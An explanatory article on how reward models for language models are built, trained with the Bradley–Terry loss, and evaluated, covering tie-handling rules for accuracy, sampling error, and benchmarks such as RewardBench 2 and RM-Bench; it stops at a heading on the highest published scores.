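# Reward-model accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar preference data, and why scores collapse to a few values

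## What is a reward model, and what is it used for?

A reward model scores a language model's responses, standing in for a person's judgement or for a check such as running a program against its tests. It takes a prompt (the text that a user sends) and one or more responses, and returns a number or a verdict on their quality. Developers use reward models because training a language model takes far more judgements than people can supply, and because many tasks, such as writing an engaging story, have no automatic check. The language model being scored is called the policy.

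Much of current practice goes back to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a model called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model, or policy, so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

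### How people's choices become training data

A reward model usually learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen (better) response and a rejected (worse) one. Annotators could instead grade each response on an absolute scale, but Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPM* that such grades cost more to collect in bulk than comparisons do.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA collected preference data. The team took prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations and generated two responses to each, using two different models from a pool of 17. Three to five annotators compared the responses on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators who saw hardly any difference still had to favor one response. Annotators could also declare both responses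 invalid, and the team discarded any sample where one did. For each remaining sample, the team kept the three annotations closest to one another, and dropped the sample if those three were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three and rounded to a whole number. The team published the samples that averaged to zero after rounding but did not train on them. The published set has 40,476 samples.

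In one example from the annotators' guidelines, the prompt asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. Response 2 gives the right date and city but names England. Under the guidelines, Response 1 is better even though it contains two errors and Response 2 only one, because the user asked who won. Suppose that four annotators mark this pair −3, −2, −2 and +1. These marks are illustrative, as are the scores for the same pair below. The +1 drops out as the outlier, the other three average −2.33, and the pair enters the dataset as −2, "Response 1 is better". For training, Response 1 becomes the chosen response and Response 2 the rejected one.

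OpenAI's labellers instead ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

Preference labels are noisy, however the pairs are produced. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People are also inconsistent with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, though the sample was small and the task rather subjective. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA report much higher agreement, a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect), but they calculated it after removing outliers and the most disputed samples. A reward model that reproduced every label in an unfiltered dataset would also reproduce a good deal of noise.

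### Three kinds of reward model

The scalar-head reward model is the older design. It starts as an ordinary language model, which converts text into a long list of numbers called the hidden representation and uses that list to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The developer replaces the prediction step with a small layer that turns the hidden representation at the end of the response into one real number. Such a model might output 2.0 for the Spain response and, in a separate pass, 1.0 for the England response.

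A generative reward model keeps the ability to write and gives its judgement as text. The pointwise version reads one response at a time. The model that Song and colleagues trained writes a critique and then a score between 0.0 and 10.0, following a rubric in its instructions. For example, partly helpful responses with significant flaws get 4 to 6, and largely unhelpful ones get 1 to 4. The Spain response might get 5.0 and the England response 2.0.

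In the pairwise version, the model reads both responses together and picks the better one, so its verdict on the football pair contains no number. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model produces the letter A or B, often after some written reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) defines a pointwise model as a function from a prompt and a response to a number, and a pairwise model as a function from a prompt and two responses to one of those responses.

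| Kind of reward model | What it reads | Possible output for the football pair |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar-head | One response at a time | 2.0 for Spain, 1.0 for England |
| Generative, pointwise | One response at a time | A critique and 5.0 for Spain, a critique and 2.0 for England |
| Generative, pairwise | Both responses together | Reasoning, then "A" (the Spain response) |

Some reward models mix these designs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists one that writes a critique before giving a continuous score, and another that reads pairs but outputs a continuous score. NVIDIA's generative model scores each response from 1 to 5 and, when given two, adds a ranking from 1 to 6. Its instructions require a strict ranking even when the two individual scores are equal, which suggests that a five-point scale easily produces ties.

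The designs also differ greatly in how much compute they need. A scalar-head model uses roughly as much as generating one token, whereas a generative model may write hundreds of tokens, and Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put the difference at more than a hundredfold for a single judgement. Pairwise models need even more compute as the number of candidates grows, since comparing every response with every other takes 28 comparisons for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Scoring each response separately prevents this, because numbers can always be ordered.

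### The Bradley–Terry model

A scalar-head model outputs scores, but its training data contain only comparisons. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two (Zermelo studied a similar one in 1929). *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) introduces it using teams. Each team has a positive strength, and the probability that one team beats another is the first team's strength divided by the sum of both strengths.

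In reward modelling the responses take the place of the teams, and the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of the chosen response gives

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. It equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the chosen response's score rises further above the other. With scores of 2.0 and 1.0, the strengths are about 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is about 0.73, which is also the value of σ(1.0). So the model predicts that about 73 in 100 judgements would favour the Spain response.

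The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs in the training data:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

For the football pair, the loss is 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the two scores were equal and 1.31 if they were swapped. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which it does by raising the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. The loss never quite reaches zero, so there is always some pressure towards larger gaps.

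The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score gives the football pair 102.0 and 101.0, but the difference is still 1.0, the probability still 0.73 and the loss still 0.31. A raw score of 2.0 therefore has no absolute meaning. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, the constant could even vary from prompt to prompt, so a 2.0 on one prompt need not indicate a better response than a 1.0 on another. Multiplying the scores does change the probability. Doubling the original scores to 4.0 and 2.0 doubles the difference and raises the predicted probability to 0.88.

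Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that the labellers' own sample answers averaged zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that reading a score as a degree of confidence, for instance to block unsafe answers below some threshold, requires a separate calibration step. By contrast, a 5.0 under a written rubric has a stated meaning, though whether a generative model applies its rubric evenly needs testing.

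### Choosing responses and training the policy

The simpler of the two main uses is best-of-N. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this does not change the policy itself, and that the extra computation happens when the model responds to a prompt. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) derives a training objective from the procedure and shows that this objective also depends only on their order, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores does not change it.

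Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely in future, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which appeared in 2024 in the DeepSeekMath paper. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses and computes an advantage for each one:

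advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

In GRPO, the distances between scores matter as well as their order. If four responses score 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average is 1.5 and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so GRPO encourages the top two. If the scores are instead 3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same and best-of-four would return the same response. But the average is now 0.825, which puts the second-best response below average with an advantage of −0.50, so GRPO discourages it.

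Wang and colleagues, in *RRC*, argue that a reward for reinforcement learning should preserve the order of the responses and that its differences should be proportional to the differences in quality. They convert a pairwise model's verdicts into numbers by comparing the sampled responses with one another and counting each one's wins, and they argue that win counts meet both requirements. The claim about differences seems too strong, because consistent verdicts always give four responses 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, however large or small the differences in quality are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that learning is slow when a reward model scores the policy's likely responses too close together, even if it ranks them perfectly.

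### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Test data are in-domain when they come from the same sources as the training data, and out-of-domain when their sources differ in some stated way. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 instead of people. Their in-domain test used other UltraFeedback pairs. They ran two kinds of out-of-domain test, one on paraphrased and translated versions of the responses, which keep the task but change the wording, and one on maths and code datasets, which change the task itself. A reward model may do well on one kind and poorly on the other, so the type of difference needs to be stated. Reinforcement learning can also take a reward model out of domain, because the policy changes as it trains and may begin to write responses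 unlike any in the preference data.

A reward model should rank responses correctly, on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and its scores should take enough distinct values to be useful. The usual measure of ranking is accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, under some rule for ties. A model that gives 7 out of 10 to nearly every decent response may seldom score the worse of two responses higher, but it is little help in choosing between them or in training a policy to write better ones.

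## How is a reward model's accuracy calculated, and what happens to ties?

An evaluator measures accuracy on preference pairs that the reward model did not see in training, and in some of those pairs the two responses may get equal scores. In their study of reward models trained on UltraFeedback, Razin and colleagues give such a pair half a point:

accuracy = (W + T/2) / N.

Accuracy is (W + T/2) / N, where W is the number of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, T is the number of ties, and N is the total number of pairs. A tie earns half a point, the average result of guessing at random. If a model ranks six pairs out of ten correctly, ranks two wrongly and ties on two, its accuracy is (6 + 1) / 10, or 70%. A model that gives every response the same score gets 50%.

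Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between the scores. The football pair adds one to W whether the Spain and England responses score 2.0 and 1.0 or 1.001 and 1.000. So accuracy gives full credit for preferences so slight that they may be noise. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that score research ideas, counts these near ties separately, defining them as differences below 0.1 once the scores are on a common scale. The reward models trained for that project produce exact ties on about 1% of pairs or fewer, but near ties on up to 8%.

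### Three rules for ties

Reward models that write a whole-number rating often give two responses the same score because the scale has only a handful of values, while scalar-head models seldom do. Among the 21 reward models compared in *IdeaReward*, those restricted to whole numbers often had exact-tie rates above 40–60%. Song and colleagues trained a model that can give decimal scores between 0.0 and 10.0, and it still tied on 8.2% of pairs across their benchmarks.

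One alternative to half credit is to drop the tied pairs and calculate accuracy on the rest, as W / (W + L), where L is the number of pairs in which the rejected response scores higher. Published benchmarks usually do this, according to *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that score videos. Another alternative is to count ties as errors, which gives W / N. The model in the ten-pair example would score 75% with ties dropped and 60% with ties counted as errors.

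Both alternatives to half credit are easy to exploit. Dropping ties rewards a model for tying on difficult pairs, and a model that tied on everything except one easy pair could score 100%. Counting ties as errors penalises a tie as heavily as scoring the worse response higher. A developer could avoid this penalty by adding tiny random numbers to the scores, which would turn about half the ties into correct answers without improving the model. Neither trick works against half credit. But half credit gives about the same accuracy to a model that ties on every pair and one that ranks every pair at random, so the tie rate is worth reporting as well.

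Whether ties are excluded or counted as errors can change how models rank. *IsoVRBench* ranks nine video reward models under both rules, and only three keep the same place. VisionReward ranks second when ties are excluded, with 71.3% accuracy, but it ties on 21% of pairs. Counting those ties as errors lowers its accuracy to about 56% and its rank to seventh. PickScore hardly ever ties, so its accuracy is about 70% under both rules, and it rises from fifth to second because other models fall.

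All of this assumes that one response is better. Some test sets also contain pairs that people rated as equal, for which a tie may be the right answer. *R²LR* (2026), a paper on scoring edited images, uses a separate measure for each case. On pairs with a human preference, equal scores count as errors. When the test includes human ties, the model gets those pairs right only if it also gives equal scores, and for models with continuous scores, any difference below a set threshold counts as a tie.

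### A worked example

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports enough detail to compare the three rules on the same two models. Its Thinking Reward Model is Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, further trained to write a checklist for an image, check the image against it and then give a score from 0 to 10. The model scores images, but the arithmetic is the same as for text. On GenAI-T2I, a benchmark of images generated from text prompts, the original Qwen3.5-9B tied on 40.9% of pairs and the Thinking Reward Model on 12.2%.

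| Rule | Formula | Untrained model | Trained model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties dropped | W / (W + L) | 58.9% | 71.2% | 12.3 |
| Half credit | (W + T/2) / N | 54.6% | 68.4% | 13.8 |
| Ties as errors | W / N | about 35% | about 63% | about 28 |

Bai and colleagues published the accuracies with ties dropped and with ties given half credit. The accuracies with ties counted as errors can be calculated from the tie rates and the accuracies with ties dropped. The untrained model gives the two responses different scores in 59.1% of the pairs and ranks 58.9% of those pairs correctly, so its accuracy with ties as errors is 0.591 × 0.589 = 34.8%. For the trained model, it is 0.878 × 0.712 = 62.5%. The gap between the two models is more than twice as large as it is with ties dropped.

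Adding half the tie rate to these results gives 55.3% and 68.6%, which should match the published half-credit figures of 54.6% and 68.4%. Rounding alone does not explain the 0.7-point difference in the first pair. Bai and colleagues left out outputs from which they could not extract a score, and they may have done so differently for the two calculations. Working backwards from the published half-credit figures gives 34.2% and 62.3% with ties counted as errors, so the gap between the two results is about 28 points either way.

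Most of that gap comes from the trained model tying less often, and a smaller part from its being right more often when it doesn't tie. Tying less often accounts for an even larger share of the gap on a second benchmark, MMRB2. The untrained model ties on 56.6% of the image-generation pairs and the trained one on 20.7%. With ties dropped, they score 59.4% and 67.9%, a gap of 8.5 points. With ties counted as errors, they would score about 26% and 54%, a gap of 28 points. The untrained model is right more often than not when it doesn't tie, even though an accuracy of 26% looks far worse than guessing.

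Half credit is the fairest of the three rules for someone who would choose at random between tied responses, because it gives the accuracy they would get on average. Ties also cause other problems in reinforcement learning, which accuracy does not measure under any rule.

### One right answer among four

Some benchmarks use groups of four responses instead of pairs. For most of its prompts, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) combines one chosen response with three rejected ones and counts the reward model as correct only if it scores the chosen response highest. This measure, called best-of-4 accuracy, lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. Malik and colleagues wanted a wider range between chance and a perfect score because accuracies close to chance are hard to interpret, especially on difficult material.

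Best-of-4 accuracy is not comparable with pairwise accuracy, because the model must rank the chosen response above all three rejected ones to get a group right. Suppose a model gets 90% of these comparisons right. If its mistakes all fall in different groups, 30% of groups are wrong and best-of-4 accuracy is 70%. If the mistakes cluster so that each group is either entirely right or entirely wrong, best-of-4 accuracy is 90%. The score can fall anywhere in that range, so a drop from 90% on pairs to 75% on groups of four need not mean that the second test contains harder material.

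Malik and colleagues extend the coin-toss principle to ties among four responses. The model gets half a point if the chosen response ties for the top score with one other response, a third of a point if it ties with two others, and a quarter if all four tie. They apply this rule when a generative model rates each response separately from 1 to 10, and they note that such models often give several of the four responses the same rating. They also tried showing the model all four responses and asking for the best, and they report whichever method worked better for each model.

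*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) is much stricter about ties. On most of this benchmark of long responses, the model must again pick one chosen response out of four, and if a rejected response ties with the chosen one, the whole group counts as an error. Under this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 6.8% on questions to be answered from retrieved documents when it rated responses one at a time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. When it saw the four responses together and picked the best, it scored 69.4%. The same change improved GPT-4.1's score less, from 53.1% to 74.6% across the whole benchmark.

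Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures to identical scores. Ties must explain much of the result, since a model whose scores track quality at all could hardly fall so far below 25% without many of them. But seeing the alternatives side by side may also make the task easier. Partial credit for ties would have shown how much of the improvement came from having fewer ties and how much from side-by-side comparison. The overall scores also need careful interpretation because the average combines parts of the benchmark where guessing earns 25% with the reasoning part, which uses pairs, so guessing earns 50%.

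### Does the order of the responses matter?

A pairwise reward model's output may depend on which response comes first. The usual check is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time.

Bai and colleagues had three general-purpose models judge MMRB2's image-editing pairs in both orders. Qwen3.5-9B changed its verdict on 54.7% of the pairs when the order changed. Random guessing would change it on 50% on average. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy doesn't reveal this inconsistency, because it was nearly the same in each order, at 51.3% and 51.5%. When a verdict flips, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so the pair contributes 50% to the accuracy averaged over both orders.

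*Open Rubric System* (2026) presents a pairwise judge that works from written criteria, and it treats conflicting verdicts as a tie. The three tie rules can therefore be applied to pairwise models too, and they reveal a difference that doesn't show up in average accuracy. The other two models in the test were Qwen3-VL-8B and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The table gives their published averages and flip rates, along with the accuracies calculated from them if a flip counts as a tie.

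| Model | Verdict flips | Average of both orders (half credit) | Flips dropped | Flips as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 51.4% | about 53% | about 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1% | 62.0% | about 71% | about 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.5% | 65.8% | about 71% | about 53% |

The two VL models are equally accurate when their verdicts are consistent after the responses are swapped. The larger model does better on average because its verdicts are consistent more often.

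Judging each pair in both orders doubles the computation, and some benchmarks also require several pairings per test item. RM-Bench provides three differently worded versions of each chosen and each rejected response, to test whether style affects the reward model's judgement. This makes nine pairings, so *Open Rubric System* needs 18 judgements per item. A model that scores each response separately needs only six scores, and the order of the responses cannot affect them.

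### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of all the comparisons that a reward model might face, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error estimates how much the result typically varies for this reason. For an accuracy p measured on n independent test items,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

The part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, has 160 prompts. The best model that Malik and colleagues list for it, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 66.3%. The standard error is √(0.663 × 0.337 / 160), or 3.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval of about two standard errors each way runs from 59% to 74%. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second with 61.9%, well inside that interval. With only 160 prompts, these two percentages can't establish which model is better. Comparing the models prompt by prompt would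 be more sensitive, since both were tested on the same prompts.

Larger tests narrow the range, but halving the standard error takes four times as many items. Song and colleagues use JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, and a set of 10,200 human preferences. The standard error is 2.3 points on JudgeBench at an accuracy of 75%, and 0.5 points on the larger set at 65%. Averaging scores across the parts of a benchmark can lose some of this precision. RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight, although they range from 102 to 495 prompts. For the Skywork model, the standard error of the overall score is about 1.1 points, and nearly all of it comes from the three smallest domains. This estimate treats the score for one of them, which combines accuracy with a second measure, as a plain accuracy.

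Dropping ties also makes the sample smaller. If a model ties on 40.9% of pairs, only 59.1% remain, which raises the standard error by about 30%.

Human votes raise the same issue. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models and may declare a tie. In one of the closer contests, a 90% chance of detecting the better model would take 186 votes in the best case, where ties are dropped. It would take 300 if each tie counts as half a vote for each model, and 385 if every tie counts against the same model. Including ties requires more votes because it shrinks the measured margin between the models from 0.133 to 0.105 or 0.093, and the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin.

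### Errors in running the test

The software that runs a test can also change the result. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes an example from the tool released with RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. A user ran one reward model on the same UltraFeedback pairs three times, changing only the batch size (the number of inputs processed together), which should not affect the score. The model scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%.

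The tool's developers found several faults, mostly in the reward models themselves or in the widely used software library underneath. One older type of model gave five different scores, between −1.98 and −2.74, to five identical copies of a text in one batch. In another case, the step that shortens long inputs cut off the marker at the end of the response, where a scalar-head model computes its score. Some models had been published with several outputs instead of the one a reward model should have. Users could also pick the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's message from the response.

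The developers changed how the tool shortened and padded its inputs. With that change and the correct template, the model from the original complaint scored between 45.2% and 46.1% at four batch sizes. A stronger model's score still moved from 76.4% to 77.6%. Changing the batch size slightly changes how the computer rounds numbers, and a small change in a score is enough to reverse the ranking of a close pair. Models that score chosen and rejected responses further apart should be less sensitive. Interconnects concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results. Adding more test pairs would not remove this error, so a one-point lead on a leaderboard is weak evidence that a model is better, even when the test is large.

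### How high can accuracy go?

If each label in a test set reflects one person's opinion, and people disagree, no reward model can match every label. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, but the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on their labels may be above 73%, because a model can learn the majority view while each labeller sometimes departs from it.

If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect on a test with one annotator per pair is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose that a share q of annotators prefers the more popular response in a pair. Two annotators then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², and a model that always picks the popular response agrees with a randomly chosen annotator with probability q. If q is the same for every pair, 73% agreement implies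 that q is 0.84, so the best model scores 84%. At the other extreme, annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but the best model matches the chosen annotator on all of the first group and half of the second, which is 73% of pairs.

In the 2026 study of chatbot memory, participants agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time. By the same reasoning, the best possible model of those participants would match their choices between 68% and 80% of the time. The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so its standard error is more than 5 points.

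A reward model that scores well above such a ceiling may have been trained on the test pairs or may have learned the habits of particular annotators.

Collecting more opinions on each pair raises the ceiling. If each annotator picks the popular response 84% of the time, the majority of three annotators picks it 93% of the time. This is one reason to collect several annotations per pair, as NVIDIA's team did with three to five. Another option is to choose questions that don't depend on opinion. Malik and colleagues use small programs to check whether responses to their precise-instruction prompts obey the instruction.

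Benchmark builders can also discard pairs on which judges disagree. For the factual part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses as accurate or inaccurate, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which response in each group was the most accurate, and discarded the roughly 30% of groups on which the two models disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, though two language models can make the same mistake. It also makes the test easier, since the discarded groups are probably among the hardest, and a reward model will still have to score similar cases when it is used to train a policy.

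## What do the main benchmarks test, and how well do reward models score?

A benchmark for reward models is a fixed set of prompts and responses in which the builders have marked the better response. Benchmarks differ in where the prompts come from, who wrote the responses and how the builders decided which was better. Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar-head model from 2025, scores 93.7% on pairs from the oldest of the main benchmarks and about 49% when choosing among four responses on a benchmark from 2026.

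### RewardBench and its first successors

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released RewardBench, the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models, in 2024. It has four categories of preference pairs, called Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Many of the pairs differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. The prompts came from earlier datasets. Starling-RM-34B led the first leaderboard. It scores only 45.5% on RewardBench 2, according to a comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026).

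RM-Bench (2024) tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the benchmark's 1,327 prompts. For the 129 chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, and the benchmark's builders inserted factual errors to make the rejected ones. For the 228 coding and 529 maths prompts, unit tests and known answers determine which response is correct. Another 284 prompts are harmful requests, which the better response refuses. The remaining 157 are requests that only sound harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and the better response answers them.

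RM-Bench writes each response in three styles, from short and plain to long and heavily formatted. Pairing each version of the better response with each version of the worse one gives nine pairs, which fall into three levels. In Easy pairs the better response has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style. The final score is the average of the three levels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 92.4% on Easy pairs, 75.2% on Normal pairs and 45.5% on Hard pairs. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three levels, but this model's score on Hard pairs is below the 50% expected from guessing.

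Preference Proxy Evaluations, or PPE (2024), has two halves. The human-preference half contains 10,200 votes from Chatbot Arena on 20 language models, in more than 121 languages, according to *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026). The chosen response is the one the user preferred. The correctness half uses five existing tests with checkable answers: GPQA (graduate-level science), MATH, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), IFEval (instructions that a program can check) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). This half can also test best-of-N selection, with up to 32 responses per prompt. In this best-of-N setting, Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model scores 44.7% on GPQA and 69.4% on MBPP+.

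RMB (2024) covers 49 kinds of real-world use, divided between helpfulness and harmlessness. Its prompts come from real users but had already appeared in other datasets, and its labels reflect preferences rather than verified answers. RMB tests models on pairs of responses and on larger groups in which the best response must beat all the others. The groups are much harder. On RMB's safety and coding parts, *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model acting as a judge, scores 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% on groups.

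JudgeBench (2024) pairs a correct response with an incorrect one for difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, taken from existing tests. GPT-4o wrote both responses in the 350-pair version, so a judge can't just favour the stronger model. When GPT-4o judges these pairs, it picks the correct response for 50.6% of the knowledge questions, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scores 86.2% on JudgeBench as a whole at its highest effort setting.

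### RewardBench 2

Ai2 published RewardBench 2 in 2025. Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% are questions that real users asked chatbots. They come from unreleased conversations in the WildChat project that the users had agreed to share. Twenty language models wrote most of the responses, and people wrote some.

Because the benchmark uses unreleased prompts, reward models are unlikely to have trained on them, at least before its release. Unreleased prompts also keep the benchmark separate from the tests that developers later use on the policy. If the two shared questions, a reward model's score could appear to predict the policy's results partly because of the overlap. Malik and colleagues therefore compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. This check, called decontamination, does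 not cover the data that developers use to train reward models, which could come to include the benchmark's prompts now that they are public.

The table lists the scores of two strong systems in each of the six domains. The first, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a scalar-head model whose scores come from Malik and colleagues. The second, OpenRS, is the pairwise judge from *Open Rubric System*, running on an unmodified Qwen3-235B model.

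| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | Skywork 8B | OpenRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains no factual errors | 84.6% | 97.0% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It obeys a constraint that a program can check | 66.3% | 73.5% |
| Maths | 183 | It reaches the right answer | 77.6% | 92.0% |
| Safety | 450 | It helps or declines as the request warrants | 96.7% | 95.6% |
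| Focus | 495 | It answers the question that the user asked | 98.4% | 86.8% |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several right answers | 81.2% | 99.0% |
| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1% | 90.7% |

The rejected responses come from different sources in each domain. For Factuality, some came from models told to include subtle errors. For Focus, a language model slightly changed the user's question, and answers to the changed question served as the rejected responses. These are fluent and look relevant but don't answer the original question. For Maths, Malik and colleagues took the most common answer among many responses as provisionally correct, then checked every item by hand. The Safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset about when a model should decline a request. GPT-4o judged the responses against written rules, and people verified them. The Ties prompts, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", are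 scored separately, and their score also reflects how evenly a model treats the right answers.

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, falls from 95.1% to 76.5%. Some of the drop comes from the format, since most of the new benchmark asks for the best of four responses rather than the better of two. But a model that judges 95.1% of pairs correctly should pick the best of four at least 85% of the time, even if every mistake falls in a different group. The actual score is nearly nine points below that, so the new material seems to be harder as well. This estimate is rough because it treats the domain averages as plain accuracies.

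### What the 2026 benchmarks add

The benchmarks above assume that one response is better for everyone. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether a reward model can change its preference when the prompt asks for something different. They took 1,097 questions and tasks from existing datasets and had language models write four responses to each, differing in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models also wrote new prompts to make each response the right one in turn. For example, one task is to define armed robbery. A short, formal response is best when the user wants a precise legal definition, and a long, casual one is best when the user is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers.

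Each of these prompts also has two paraphrases, so every item has four responses and twelve prompts. Zhou and Li measure accuracy on pairs, best-of-4 accuracy, and how often a model ranks all four responses identically under the three wordings. The best of 24 models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gets 70.0% of pairs and about 49% of groups right. Since all the responses to the maths and coding tasks passed a correctness check, a model can't do well there just by spotting wrong answers. Language models wrote nearly everything, though, and people inspected only a 20% sample.

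Long-form RewardBench, by Huang and colleagues, tests reward models on responses of at least 200 tokens. Chosen responses average about 3,200 tokens and rejected ones about 2,700. The benchmark's five subsets cover general questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. The mathematical reasoning labels are based on known answers. For the other four subsets, GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed that the chosen response was better than each of the three rejected ones. Chosen responses are longer on average in every subset, by about 55% for retrieved documents, so a model biased toward longer responses has some advantage. Huang and colleagues argue that longer answers to such prompts often contain more useful information.

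Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B leads with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, but its 0.3-point lead over GPT-4.1 means little. The results for the two Skywork V2 models also look odd. They score 87.5% and 85.9% on general questions, where no other listed model exceeds 61.1%, and about 57% on retrieved documents, where most others score around 70% or more. Swapping the two columns for these models would remove the anomaly. The same table gives the 8B Skywork model 74.5% on RewardBench 2, but Malik and colleagues report 84.1%, so there may be copying errors.

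*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to questions about arts, lifestyle and society. For each question, the dataset also records what the user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the chosen response to meet these criteria and the rejected response to avoid them. Human annotators rated how well the responses met the criteria, and the average in each domain was at least 4.8 out of 5 for chosen responses and about 1.5 for rejected ones.

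In the main test, the reward model sees the question but no information about the user. Ma and colleagues left out the user's history because most reward models have never trained on such material, and adding it made them less accurate. Gemini 3 Flash scores highest, at 72.4% to 75.9% depending on the domain. It is unclear how much of this score reflects personalisation, since a model that has no information about the user can only guess what most people would want. The rejected responses are also somewhat worse in general. In the society domain, for example, annotators rated their helpfulness 4.30, against 4.97 for the chosen ones. A model can therefore beat chance by judging general quality alone, but nobody could reach 100% without information about the user.

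Other new benchmarks cover narrower uses. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests legal preferences and lists earlier benchmarks for images, retrieved documents and AI agents.

### The highest published scores

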